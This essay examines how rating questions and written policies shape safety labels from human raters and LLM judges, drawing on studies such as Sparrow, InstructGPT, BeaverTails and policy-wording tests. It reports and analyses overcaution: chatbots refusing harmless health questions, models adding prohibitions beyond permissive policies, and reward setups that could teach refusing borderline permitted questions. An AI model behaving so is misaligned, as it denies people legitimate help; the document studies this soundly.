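### One stated rule at a time

DeepMind's raters judged rule violations directly. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." A participant saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers reduced the scale to "break" and "follow" and discarded the "unsure" answers.

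This is a normative question, and some of the rules include their own exceptions. For example, Sparrow must not offer financial advice but may answer general questions about investment. Raters therefore have less need to invent exceptions, as people did for the guide dog. The setup might instead lead raters to report more violations, because someone who has just spent several minutes trying to provoke a violation has a reason to see one.

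No rater had to combine verdicts on different rules. A model learned to predict the verdict for each rule, and Sparrow's training reward included the average of these predictions. A clear breach of one of the 23 rules changes that average by only about 4% of its range, before any rescaling, so a single breach has far less effect than in BeaverTails, where one risky category out of 14 is enough to label a pair unsafe.

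Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 dialogues in which participants tried to make the chatbot break either a specific rule or a general ban on statements that "could be considered harmful". Other raters then judged all the dialogues against all the rules, with two raters per rule. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule.

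A classifier that received the text of each rule also detected violations better than one that learned only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that didn't, it gave the rule-breaking one a higher violation score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other classifier.

Both of Sparrow's questions call for a verdict, so asking about facts instead of violations can't explain the higher agreement on the specific rules. Agreement is higher because those rules leave raters less to interpret. This matters for understanding BeaverTails, whose abandoned question about safety was as broad as Sparrow's general rule. Similarly, OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT at first marked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked about narrower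 things instead, such as sexual or violent content.

Each of these projects replaced a vague question with specific ones, whereas the raters in the 2023 study who were asked about rule violations already had a specific code to apply. Better agreement on BeaverTails or Sparrow is therefore a good reason to spell out the standard, but it doesn't show that feature questions work better than a direct question about an equally specific rule.

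### Raters who do the weighing

InstructGPT's rating form mixed questions about features with requests for verdicts. For each reply, a rater gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes/no questions. Many were about content, such as whether the reply contained violence, expressed an opinion, or denigrated a protected class. Another was whether the reply was "inappropriate for customer assistant", which depends on what people should expect from an assistant. The rater then ranked all the replies to the same prompt, usually four to nine. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the yes/no answers to help evaluate the finished models.

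Raters had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness with guidance but no formula. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. But a much more helpful reply could rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and little was at stake. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. When collecting the training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. A rater following the instructions could therefore have ranked the same two replies in opposite orders for training and evaluation.

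*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, used a more elaborate form of the same kind. More than 6,400 raters compared pairs of replies for a dataset of over 40,000 samples. They ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect information or an unwarranted refusal, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. Finally they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. They were supposed to use the difference between the two overall scores as a guide.

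Wang and colleagues tell their raters to consider the total impact of a reply's errors rather than their number. In their example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The second reply has fewer errors, but the rater should prefer the first because the user wanted to know the winner.

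The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues take the opposite approach, making a weighted sum of the language model's grades part of the training reward. Such a formula could also get the football question right if somebody gave the winner's name a much larger weight than the date. But that person would have to know in advance which detail the user cares about, while a rater can work it out from the question. The formula's advantage is that anyone who sees it can check how much each detail counted, which isn't possible when a rater weighs the details privately.

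HelpSteer3-Preference contains little about safety because raters flag and skip any prompt that asks for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice. A single flag removes the task whatever the user's purpose, so even a novelist's question about how a fictional prisoner could improvise a bomb gets no rating. This is another any-feature rule, applied before raters compare replies, and it removes the kind of prompt on which people would disagree about what makes a good reply.

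Wang and colleagues remove further disagreement afterward. They keep the three ratings closest to one another and drop the sample if even those differ too much. The remaining ratings agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the researchers acknowledge that some of this agreement comes from the filtering.

| Dataset or method | What the rater answers | Does the rater know the rule? | Who combines the answers? |
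|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, Civil Comments | Is the comment toxic, insulting, threatening? | No | Whoever sets the cutoff |
| InstructGPT | Content questions, suitability, overall score, ranking | General priorities | The rater |
| Sparrow | Did the chatbot follow this rule? | Yes, one rule at a time | A formula that averages predicted verdicts |
| BeaverTails | Is there a risk in any of 14 categories? | Largely, since the definitions include verdicts | A fixed rule: one risk means unsafe |
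| DICES | 16 or 24 questions about harm, bias and policy | Only as separate questions | A fixed rule: one "yes" means unsafe |
| Rule-based rewards | Is this small statement true of the reply? | A language model grades each statement | A weighted sum |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Fault checkboxes, five scores, preference | Detailed priorities | The rater |

### Forms that collect both kinds of answer

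When the same raters answer feature questions and give an overall verdict, researchers can count how often the two don't match. The forms for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference collected both. OpenAI could count the replies that raters marked as violent but still thought appropriate for a customer assistant. NVIDIA could count the replies that raters ticked for incorrect information but gave an overall score of 4 or 5. Neither company seems to have published such a count. It would probably understate the effect of the question, because people tend to keep their answers on one form consistent.

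Sparrow's re-rated dialogues are the next best evidence, because raters judged each one against both the general harm rule and the specific rules. Glaese and colleagues report how well raters agreed on each, but apparently not how often the general verdict differed from the combined specific ones. They also report that at least 19 of 566 dialogues aimed at the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered, such as certain kinds of misinformation. So in about 3% of these dialogues, a verdict built from the specific rules could omit a harm that raters would report if asked the general question.

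In BeaverTails, raters who thought a safety label was wrong could flag it during the ranking stage, and the researchers would correct it. Ji and colleagues describe such cases as rare. But these raters saw the label before they formed an opinion, and many people accept a label someone else has assigned unless it is plainly wrong. Asking them to judge safety without seeing the label might have turned up many more disagreements.

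The DICES data may show how easily people lose track of the difference. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, presents the 990 conversations with one long question that lists harmful content, bias and misinformation, then asks whether the reader perceives the reply "to be unsafe overall" for any reason. Aroyo and colleagues, however, computed their overall label from separate answers. If SimBench takes its human answers from that computed label, as seems likely, it compares a model's direct verdict with verdicts that no person directly gave. A model could then lose points even if it predicted perfectly how people would answer the long question.

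Another kind of comparison applies a different standard to the same items. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how some labels in BeaverTails and other safety datasets flip when an automated judge checks the items against a written policy. Many of these flips may have little to do with the question asked. Some datasets label only the user's prompt while others label the whole exchange, their categories don't match the policy's, and some items are borderline. The judge is also a machine, while the BeaverTails labels came from people. Because so much changes at once, a flip rate would not measure the gap between feature questions and rule questions.

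### What the raters are there to do

A form shows which question the raters answered, but not how they would have answered a different one. BeaverTails labels a reply "unsafe" if it is flagged for even one risk, and for some replies a direct verdict would probably differ. Measuring how often that happens would require a second group of raters to judge the same replies directly. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that the effect of different instructions and interfaces on labels needs more study.

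Whether such a difference would count as an error depends on why the developer asks raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or the community's views, or have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave. The wording of a question can suggest one of these roles. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" stands in for the company, while a rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" provides evidence about other people. A rater asked whether the system should be able to produce the output at all helps decide how it should behave. But an instruction that says only to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits all three roles.

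BeaverTails clearly belongs to the first type. Ji and colleagues had a standard in mind and chose raters who could reproduce it, so the "unsafe" label on the dog-meat reply is correct by their lights, even if every rater privately thought the reply harmless. DICES is different. Aroyo and colleagues wanted to record what people from different backgrounds perceive as unsafe. For that purpose, a label that turns a shoe recommendation into a safety problem misreports what the raters think, and the separate answers are more trustworthy than the overall label. (The dataset includes them, so a user can leave out the policy questions and recompute the label.)

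For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can't see the form raters filled in, so they can't tell whether an "unsafe" label in the training data was a person's verdict or the result of a single ticked box. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such design choices, or none.

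## AI models as labelers: written policies and checklists

Large language models (LLMs) now do much of the labeling that developers used to pay people to do. A model in this role is called an *LLM judge*. It receives a post, a chatbot's reply or a record of an AI system's actions, and returns a label or a score. Developers use LLM judges to moderate forums, test chatbots and supply the reward in training.

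Some LLM judges receive a whole policy and return a verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. One prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026) has the model answer with one word per policy, "Violation" if the content breaks any part of the policy and "Compliance" if it respects every part. This is the same if-then rule as in the dress code example, but here the model has to apply it, and a one-word answer doesn't show whether it did.

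Other judges work through a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria. A formula then turns their answers into a score, as in the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues. The judge may see one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric before judging each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) presents criteria one at a time in its main runs because of the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others.

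These methods resemble the rule question and the feature questions, so LLM judges might show the same gap as the raters in the 2023 experiment. A researcher could easily test this by sending a model a photograph with the dress code in one request and the same photograph with only the three feature questions in another. The same model could serve in both groups because it keeps no memory between requests. A third prompt would add the condition that the human experiment lacked, in which the rater reads the full code and then answers only the feature questions. Nobody appears to have published such a test on current models.

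*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) comes fairly close to comparing the two kinds of question. It tests models on detecting violations of written rules and, separately, on detecting harmful content without any rules. However, the two tasks use different collections of posts, so a difference in the results could come from the posts. "Harmful" is also closer to a verdict than a feature like "short skirt" is.

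*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) compares "descriptive" and "normative" prompts on the same items, but uses those terms to mean prediction and decision. Each of its 697 scenarios presents two equally qualified candidates, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalized group. The researchers asked models who was likely to be selected (descriptive) and who should be (normative), then measured how much more often a model treated the candidates equally under "should" than under "likely". The average score was +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.14 for GPT-5.5. In 255 scenarios, though, the "should" prompt also told the model to pick one candidate, and without that instruction GPT-5.5 scored close to zero (+0.02). Neither question was about whether anything broke a rule, so the scores don't show how a model would label violations.

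### The form of the request

The evidence is better for a smaller change, the layout of the task. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave seven language models the 3,000 tweets that human raters had labeled in five different layouts. The researchers kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language the same. They varied whether the model labeled for both in one request, whether it received tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labeled all the tweets three times in each of the 12 resulting designs.

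The models largely repeated their own labels when the design stayed the same (median kappa 0.91), but a model's agreement with itself fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

Reiter and colleagues estimate that the choice of design made these shares vary with a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five layouts shown to human raters. The two sets of designs differ (nobody asked the human raters for a confidence score, for example), so this doesn't show that models are exactly twice as sensitive as people. But it makes it hard to argue that models avoid the problem because they never get tired or bored.

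The direction of the effects was also unpredictable. Batches lowered the share of offensive language labels by an average of 5.9 points, but they raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. People had reported the least hate speech and offensive language when both options appeared on one screen, but the models applied both labels more often when a single request covered the two categories, with offensive language first. Anyone who runs the missing test and finds a gap of a few points between feature questions and a rule question will need to repeat it with several models and formats before attributing the gap to the question.

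### When a policy's wording changes the verdict

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed the policy but always asked the judges to label each record safe or unsafe. The records were of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. The basic policy lists six kinds of misconduct, including helping with fraud, sharing a user's data without authorization, and taking a consequential action that the user didn't verify, and a single instance of any of them makes a record unsafe.

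Some rewrites kept the policy's meaning. For a clause that bans sharing private information without verified authorization, one rewrite changed the sentence structure and another used synonyms. A third put the exception first (sharing is acceptable with verified authorization and a violation without it). Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as which exceptions apply and what to do in doubtful cases. The researchers treated a rewrite as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged.

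An LLM judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays exactly the same, so Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times. They then calculated

excess flips = share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite − share that changed on a rerun.

Without this correction, GPT-5.4 mini would look like one of the least reliable judges. It changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after an equivalent rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when rerun with no rewrite.

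Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of misconduct. In a made-up example, a user asks an agent to book a table at any Italian restaurant nearby, and the agent gives the user's phone number to the restaurant it picks. Under the strict policy, sharing data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient, so the booking is unsafe. Under the lenient policy, sharing data is unsafe only if it clearly does serious harm or clearly goes to someone the user hadn't approved, so the booking is safe.

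| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The switch from strict to lenient flipped 32 to 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to the standard in the policy. The strict policy also included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, while the lenient one included an instruction to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. In the cost model of human judgment, each rater privately decides how much doubt to tolerate, but here the policy's author decided that for the judges.

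The judges may have followed the policies too far. Many of the records come from a collection in which people labeled each one under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two human labels agree, yet the four smaller judges changed their labels on 30 to 68% of the clear records. This isn't a direct comparison, because the people may have worked with standards that were closer together than these two policies. Still, a developer who adds "when in doubt, answer unsafe" should check whether it changes the labels of cases that nobody considers doubtful.

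Equivalent rewrites had much smaller effects. Moving the exception to the front produced excess flips of 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the maximum for equivalent rewrites, although their results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure. Their conclusion that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" overstates the problem, because even for Gemini 3 Flash, changing the standard flipped more than four times as many verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite.

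Between 18 and 43% of the smaller judges' flips occurred on clear records after an equivalent rewrite, and the researchers call these flips unreasonable. They treat the range as an upper bound because putting an exception first may change what seems important. Without those rewrites, the range is 15 to 34%. The result is less alarming than it sounds because these are percentages of flips, and most verdicts didn't flip. Three of the five kinds of rewrite in the main test were equivalent, and between half and three quarters of the records with paired human labels were clear. If flips were spread evenly, 30 to 45% of them would fall into this category. Still, the judges' instability wasn't confined to hard cases.

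GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model in the test, illustrates the difference. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, yet 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. Those flips look like ordinary variation between runs. Weng and colleagues rate the model "fragile" solely because of them, which seems harsh for a judge that passed the equivalent-wording test. A developer could reduce this variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict.

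A rewrite that described safe behavior first and unsafe behavior second shifted verdicts toward "safe". The shift was statistically significant in three of the four smaller judges, though only narrowly in two (P = 0.039 and 0.049). The rewrite was not equivalent to the original, because "The agent handles data appropriately when it verifies authorization" suggests a different default from "the agent must not share data", and the default can decide a borderline case. In the 2023 experiment, people gave much the same answers whether the question mentioned "violation" or "compliance". LLM judges may be more easily swayed than people by this sort of emphasis.

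AI judges may even respond to how formal a policy looks. When the researchers added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 35 verdicts across the smaller judges flipped from safe to unsafe and 8 flipped the other way.

A judge that is stable under one policy may be unstable under another. GPT-5.4 mini had the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges under the basic policy but the most under a second policy with a different structure.

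### A formula or a single score

When an LLM judge works from a rubric, someone still has to decide how the criteria add up. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried two ways of doing this while training a small language model on questions in medicine and science. A stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether a reply meets each criterion, and a formula computes the reward:

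reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the same criteria with their importance marked, weighs them itself and gives the reply one score from 1 to 10:

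reward = f(question, reply, all criteria)

The function f is the judge, and the researchers rescaled its score to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and another made-up rubric has four items. The reply should tell the user to call an ambulance (essential), mention a possible heart attack (important), suggest noting when the pain began (optional), and avoid telling the user to drive to the hospital (pitfall). A reply that meets every item except the ambulance one scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.66. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance and avoids the pitfall scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9, which is also 0.66. Most people would much prefer the second reply, and a judge that gives a single overall score can rate it higher.

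Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 31% on a medical benchmark, is implicit aggregation's gain over a judge that had no rubric and scored each reply from 1 to 10, not its gain over fixed weighted sums.

Much of the benefit may come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. In a smaller medical test, the model scored 23.9% after training with a judge that had no rubric, 31.7% with a judge that saw a reference answer, and 35.9% with one that used a rubric and gave a single score. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics for individual questions because it missed what each question required.

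Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that once the criteria have been judged, the formula for combining those judgments hardly matters. They combined the same judgments in four ways, with different weights and groupings. Across the four methods, one judge picked the better of two replies 72.2 to 73.2% of the time, and another 71.3 to 73.3%. This doesn't contradict Gunjal and colleagues, because all four methods were fixed formulas and none let the judge give an overall score. If a single overall score is better, the advantage may arise while the judge is reading the reply, when it can consider one criterion in light of another, and in that case a better formula applied afterward wouldn't recover it.

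Qian and colleagues also provide some evidence that mistakes accumulate over a long checklist. They took replies that met every criterion and edited each one to break exactly one. The judges had to identify that criterion and no other. DeepSeek-V4 Flash managed this 27% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 34%. A judge that gets each of 15 criteria right 93% of the time, with independent errors, would also get the whole list right about 34% of the time. The results don't separate missed violations from false alarms. But if one broken criterion is enough for a violation, a single false alarm can cause an acceptable reply to be labeled a violation, as can a mistaken "yes" from a human rater.

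Checklists also tend to miss whatever they don't list. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split an answer into claims and checked each against a reference with judges that rated the answer as a whole. On a set of questions where half of the answers were incomplete, the claim-by-claim judges were 7 to 16 points less accurate, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. When the judge instead used the reference to list what the answer should contain and looked for each item, the checklist beat the overall rating by 12.5 to 21 points.

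The ranking also depended on the labels used as the standard. Zhang labeled 60 answers, judging completeness less strictly, and by those labels the claim-by-claim judges did slightly better than the overall ratings. These labels are few and come from one person, but they show how a developer could choose the wrong judge by testing against the wrong labels. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cautions that splitting a judgment into parts is "not universally superior".

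### Policies with exceptions

Real policies are harder to apply than a list of bans because some of their rules change the effect of others. A platform may ban images of sexual violence but allow them in a post that condemns it. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban, and tested ten models that can read both images and text.

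The models had to identify which rules applied to a post and, in a separate task, how the rules related to one another. The researchers scored both tasks with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, penalizes both misses and false alarms, and gives every category equal weight. The best model scores were 69.3 for identifying rules and 64.8 for relations, while two trained experts averaged 91.2 and 86.7.

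Models did best on rules about visible content, where the top score was 83.7, and worse on rules about a post's purpose, where it was 69.7. LLaVAGuard, a small model with special training in safety, had that top content score but scored zero on overrides. A judge like this would recognize the injuries in a news photograph and could easily overlook the exception for news. Its labels would then be too harsh for much the same reason as labels from an if-then rule that leaves out the exceptions. (Lu and colleagues don't report whether the errors made verdicts harsher overall.)

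Spelling out the rules and their relations did little to help models decide whether a case contained enough information for a verdict, changing scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. Lu and colleagues suspect that some of the strongest models force a decision when the evidence is missing. GPT-5.4 was right on only 10.6% of the cases in which the text, the image and the two together were all insufficient. But it was also right on only 16.2% of the cases in which each of them was sufficient, so forcing decisions doesn't seem to be its only problem.

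Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found that detailed rules do help with the final verdict. They labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, then tested each model with four versions of the policy. One version contained only the definitions of labels such as "rude" and "threat", in 242 words. The other three added the reasons behind the policy, about 1,200 words of detailed rules and exceptions, or both.

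When given only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts in a random sample than the researchers did. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and made the models more accurate. Even with the complete policy, four leading models flagged between 1.2 and 1.9 times as many of these posts as the researchers, judging by the models' published precision and recall. These ratios are rough because only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe.

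This is the closest result here to the human gap, and it goes in the same direction, with models labeling more posts as violations when given a bare definition than when given a full policy. But the cause may be different. In the 2023 experiment, both groups' labels depended on the same three features, and the rule that the second group saw added no exceptions. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models new information, including exceptions that make some posts acceptable. Their result supports writing the exceptions down, but doesn't show that asking about a violation makes an LLM judge more lenient.

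Even the complete policy left room for interpretation. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, often disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers then reviewed these disagreements and agreed on which model's decision was better in only 40% of them.

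Models can also apply unwritten exceptions. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgments about rule violations depend on a rule's purpose as well as its text, much as people's do. An LLM judge might therefore excuse a guide dog under a ban on dogs, as about half of the human participants in the restaurant study did.

Safety training can make a model stricter than the policy it is given. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 models policies that permitted everything except a short list of banned behaviors. The models often failed to adjust when a policy allowed something that safety training discourages, such as a frank sexual question on a health forum. These models may add prohibitions to the rules, whereas people in the 2023 experiment apparently applied the rules more leniently than they were written.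 Weng and colleagues' lenient policy probably caused less trouble because it required clearer evidence of harm and didn't permit anything that a model would normally reject.

### What this means for human raters

An LLM judge is a poor substitute for a human rater in the missing experiment. Changes in layout have affected models more than people, and sometimes in different directions, so finding a gap in models, or finding none, wouldn't establish whether people show one. Some of the proposed causes may not apply to models. A model could have learned from human writing to hesitate before accusing someone, but none of these studies tests that, and safety training could have taught it to prefer a false alarm to a missed violation.

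The arithmetic of stray mistakes does carry over, because it is the same whether a person or a machine makes them. Researchers could also try the strict and lenient policies with people, by telling raters explicitly what to do when in doubt and seeing whether the gap between feature questions and the rule question shrinks.

The gap between the two kinds of human labels matters more directly when developers test an LLM judge against them. Suppose people who read the policy label 25 of 100 replies as violations. Other people answer questions about the replies' features, and an if-then rule applied to their answers flags 40, including the same 25. A judge that flags exactly those 25 matches the first set of labels perfectly but misses 15 of the 40 violations in the second. A developer who has only the second set will probably rewrite the prompt to make the judge harsher, even though it was already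 good.

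## Choosing the question for raters of AI behavior

Whether that judge needs a harsher prompt depends on what the developer wants the labels for. A label might record how the company would apply its own policy, whether a reply is accurate, what most people think of it, or what the public wants chatbots to be able to say. These purposes fall under Coyne's three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. The role affects how to word the question, who should answer it and what to do when raters disagree.

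In a made-up case, a user tells a chatbot that their back hurts and they weigh 70 kilos, and asks how much paracetamol to take. The chatbot replies that an adult of that weight can take 500 milligrams to one gram every four to six hours, up to four grams in 24 hours, and should ask a pharmacist first if they have liver trouble. The company's policy bans individual medical advice, which it defines as recommending a dose to a particular person.

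| Role | Question that suits it | Who should answer | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters have misread the policy |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | Pharmacists and doctors | Somebody is mistaken |
| Evidence about opinion | Would most people call this medical advice? | A representative sample | Opinion is divided, so keep the percentages |
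| Authority | Should the system be able to say this? | A random, representative sample | A fair procedure, such as a vote, has to settle it |

The roles differ most when the designers think the raters are wrong. Designers can overrule raters whose job is to extend the designers' own judgment. If pharmacists say a dose is too high, the designers have a reason to change their minds. If the designers have given a representative group authority over what the chatbot may say, they should accept its decision even if they still disagree. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority, which takes a representative group and probably a company that has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

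Mixing the roles can defeat a project's purpose. A company that wants to know what the public thinks, for example, shouldn't dismiss raters for disagreeing with its staff. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If the question about the paracetamol reply is only "Is this harmful?", one rater may check the dose, another may think about the company's policy, and a third may imagine what their neighbors would say. Their answers can differ even if they agree about everything in the reply.

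The role doesn't by itself settle whether to ask about features or about the rule. If the company would apply its definition literally to every reply, feature labels extend its judgment well. If it would let a dose from the package leaflet pass, direct verdicts from people who know the policy will probably come closer. (Which label is correct when the two differ is a matter of dispute, but a company can at least work out which one it wants.)

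### One reply in three kinds of training

Suppose 100 raters answer the feature question, "Does the reply recommend a dose to this particular user?", and 55 say yes. Another 100 read the policy and judge whether the reply violates it, and 40 say it does. Under the company's definition these are the same question, but the majority label is "violation" in the first group and "no violation" in the second. The label proportions, 0.55 and 0.40, differ by only 15 percentage points.

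These numbers are illustrative. The gap between them is similar to the gap for meals and dogs in the 2023 experiment, and about twice the gap for text. The majority label reverses only if one proportion is above one half and the other is below it. With 75 and 60 raters instead of 55 and 40, both majority labels would be "violation".

A safety classifier trained on majority labels would learn to block this reply if raters were asked about features, and to show it if they were asked about rule violations. If the classifier is trained on every answer instead, its target is 0.55 with the feature question and 0.40 with the rule-violation question. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would still block the reply only if it was trained on the feature answers. A cautious company with a cutoff of 0.3 would block the reply either way, and one with a cutoff of 0.7 would show it either way.

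Suppose the reward for training a chatbot is a helpfulness score minus the predicted probability of a violation. The paracetamol reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness. A refusal that only tells the user to ask a pharmacist scores 0.3 and breaks no rule, so its reward is 0.3. With direct verdicts, the reward for the paracetamol reply is 0.8 − 0.40 = 0.40, which is higher than the refusal's, so training would push the chatbot toward answering. With feature labels, it is 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, so training would push the chatbot toward refusing.

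In an ordinary preference comparison, a rater sees both replies and picks one, and that choice becomes the label without any formula. But earlier labels can affect the choice, as they did in BeaverTails, where raters had to rank safe replies above unsafe ones. Under that procedure, the 55-to-45 split on the feature question becomes a unanimous preference for the refusal, because everyone who ranks the pair has to follow the earlier label. Training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula would then keep widening the gap between the two scores, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1.

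### Could feature labels make a chatbot refuse too much?

Feature questions could teach a chatbot to refuse too often, because a refusal contains no dose, no diagnosis and usually nothing else on a list of banned features, so the if-then rule doesn't count it as a violation. If feature questions also wrongly label more borderline answers as violations, a chatbot can raise its reward by refusing whenever a question is close to the topic the rule covers. It would then refuse some questions even though people who had read the rule would have accepted a direct answer.

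This is an inference from the human experiments. Nobody appears to have tested it by training two chatbots on the same replies, one with feature labels and one with direct verdicts, and counting their refusals. The effect could also be too small to notice, because the gap for text was modest and developers reward helpfulness as well as safety. They can also list an unwarranted refusal as a fault, as NVIDIA did on the rating form for HelpSteer3-Preference.

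Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless health questions. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless prompts that sounded risky, which a language model had produced by rewriting harmful health requests. Among the thousand or so hardest prompts, GPT-5 refused 53% of those in the category "unqualified medical advice", Claude Opus 4.1 refused 44%, and Qwen-Plus refused none. These rates are high partly because a prompt counted as hard only if at least ten models had refused it.

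Refusals of ordinary medical questions are much rarer. *HealMed* (2026) reports explicit refusal rates of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash across nine languages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, only two models refused anything. Claude Opus 5 refused ten conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care. These refusals are close to the paracetamol case, but the results don't show what caused them, because a refusal could come from the policy, a separate filter, or the training labels. Counts of explicit refusals also miss replies that technically answer but tell the user nothing useful.

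### Should developers split the question?

Specific questions help raters agree, although Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines can too. Answers about features also record what raters found in a reply, which a "violation" label alone does not. If somebody complains that the chatbot's reply was blocked, the company can see that raters reported that it recommended a dose, and check whether they were right.

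Feature answers are also easier to update, as with the dress code. If the company decides to allow doses that match the package leaflet, it needs to ask only one new question ("Does the dose match the leaflet?") about the replies that contain a dose, and can keep every other label.

*Aletheia* (2026), a program that helps clinicians with diagnosis, makes a similar case for a rule in ordinary code. The code checks each request for wording that asks for something and wording that indicates a hazard, such as a drug dose, before the request reaches the language model. It refuses only if it finds both, so a note that a patient has already received 500 milligrams of an antibiotic reaches the model. It handled all 21 test requests correctly, though with so few tests the true error rate could be as high as 13%. The code applies to requests and involves no raters, but it shows that an if-then rule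 needn't be harsh if it requires more than one feature.

The main argument against splitting is that a list of features leaves out context nobody thought to ask about. A user might paste in a doctor's prescription and ask what "1 g q6h" means. A reply that explains it states a dose to a particular person, so a rater could easily tick the box, while a rater who has read the policy would probably see no violation. The company can add exceptions for prescriptions, emergencies and other cases, but each one adds a question that raters can get wrong. A fixed formula also can't weigh considerations against each other as a person can, which may be why Gunjal and colleagues got better results from overall scores.

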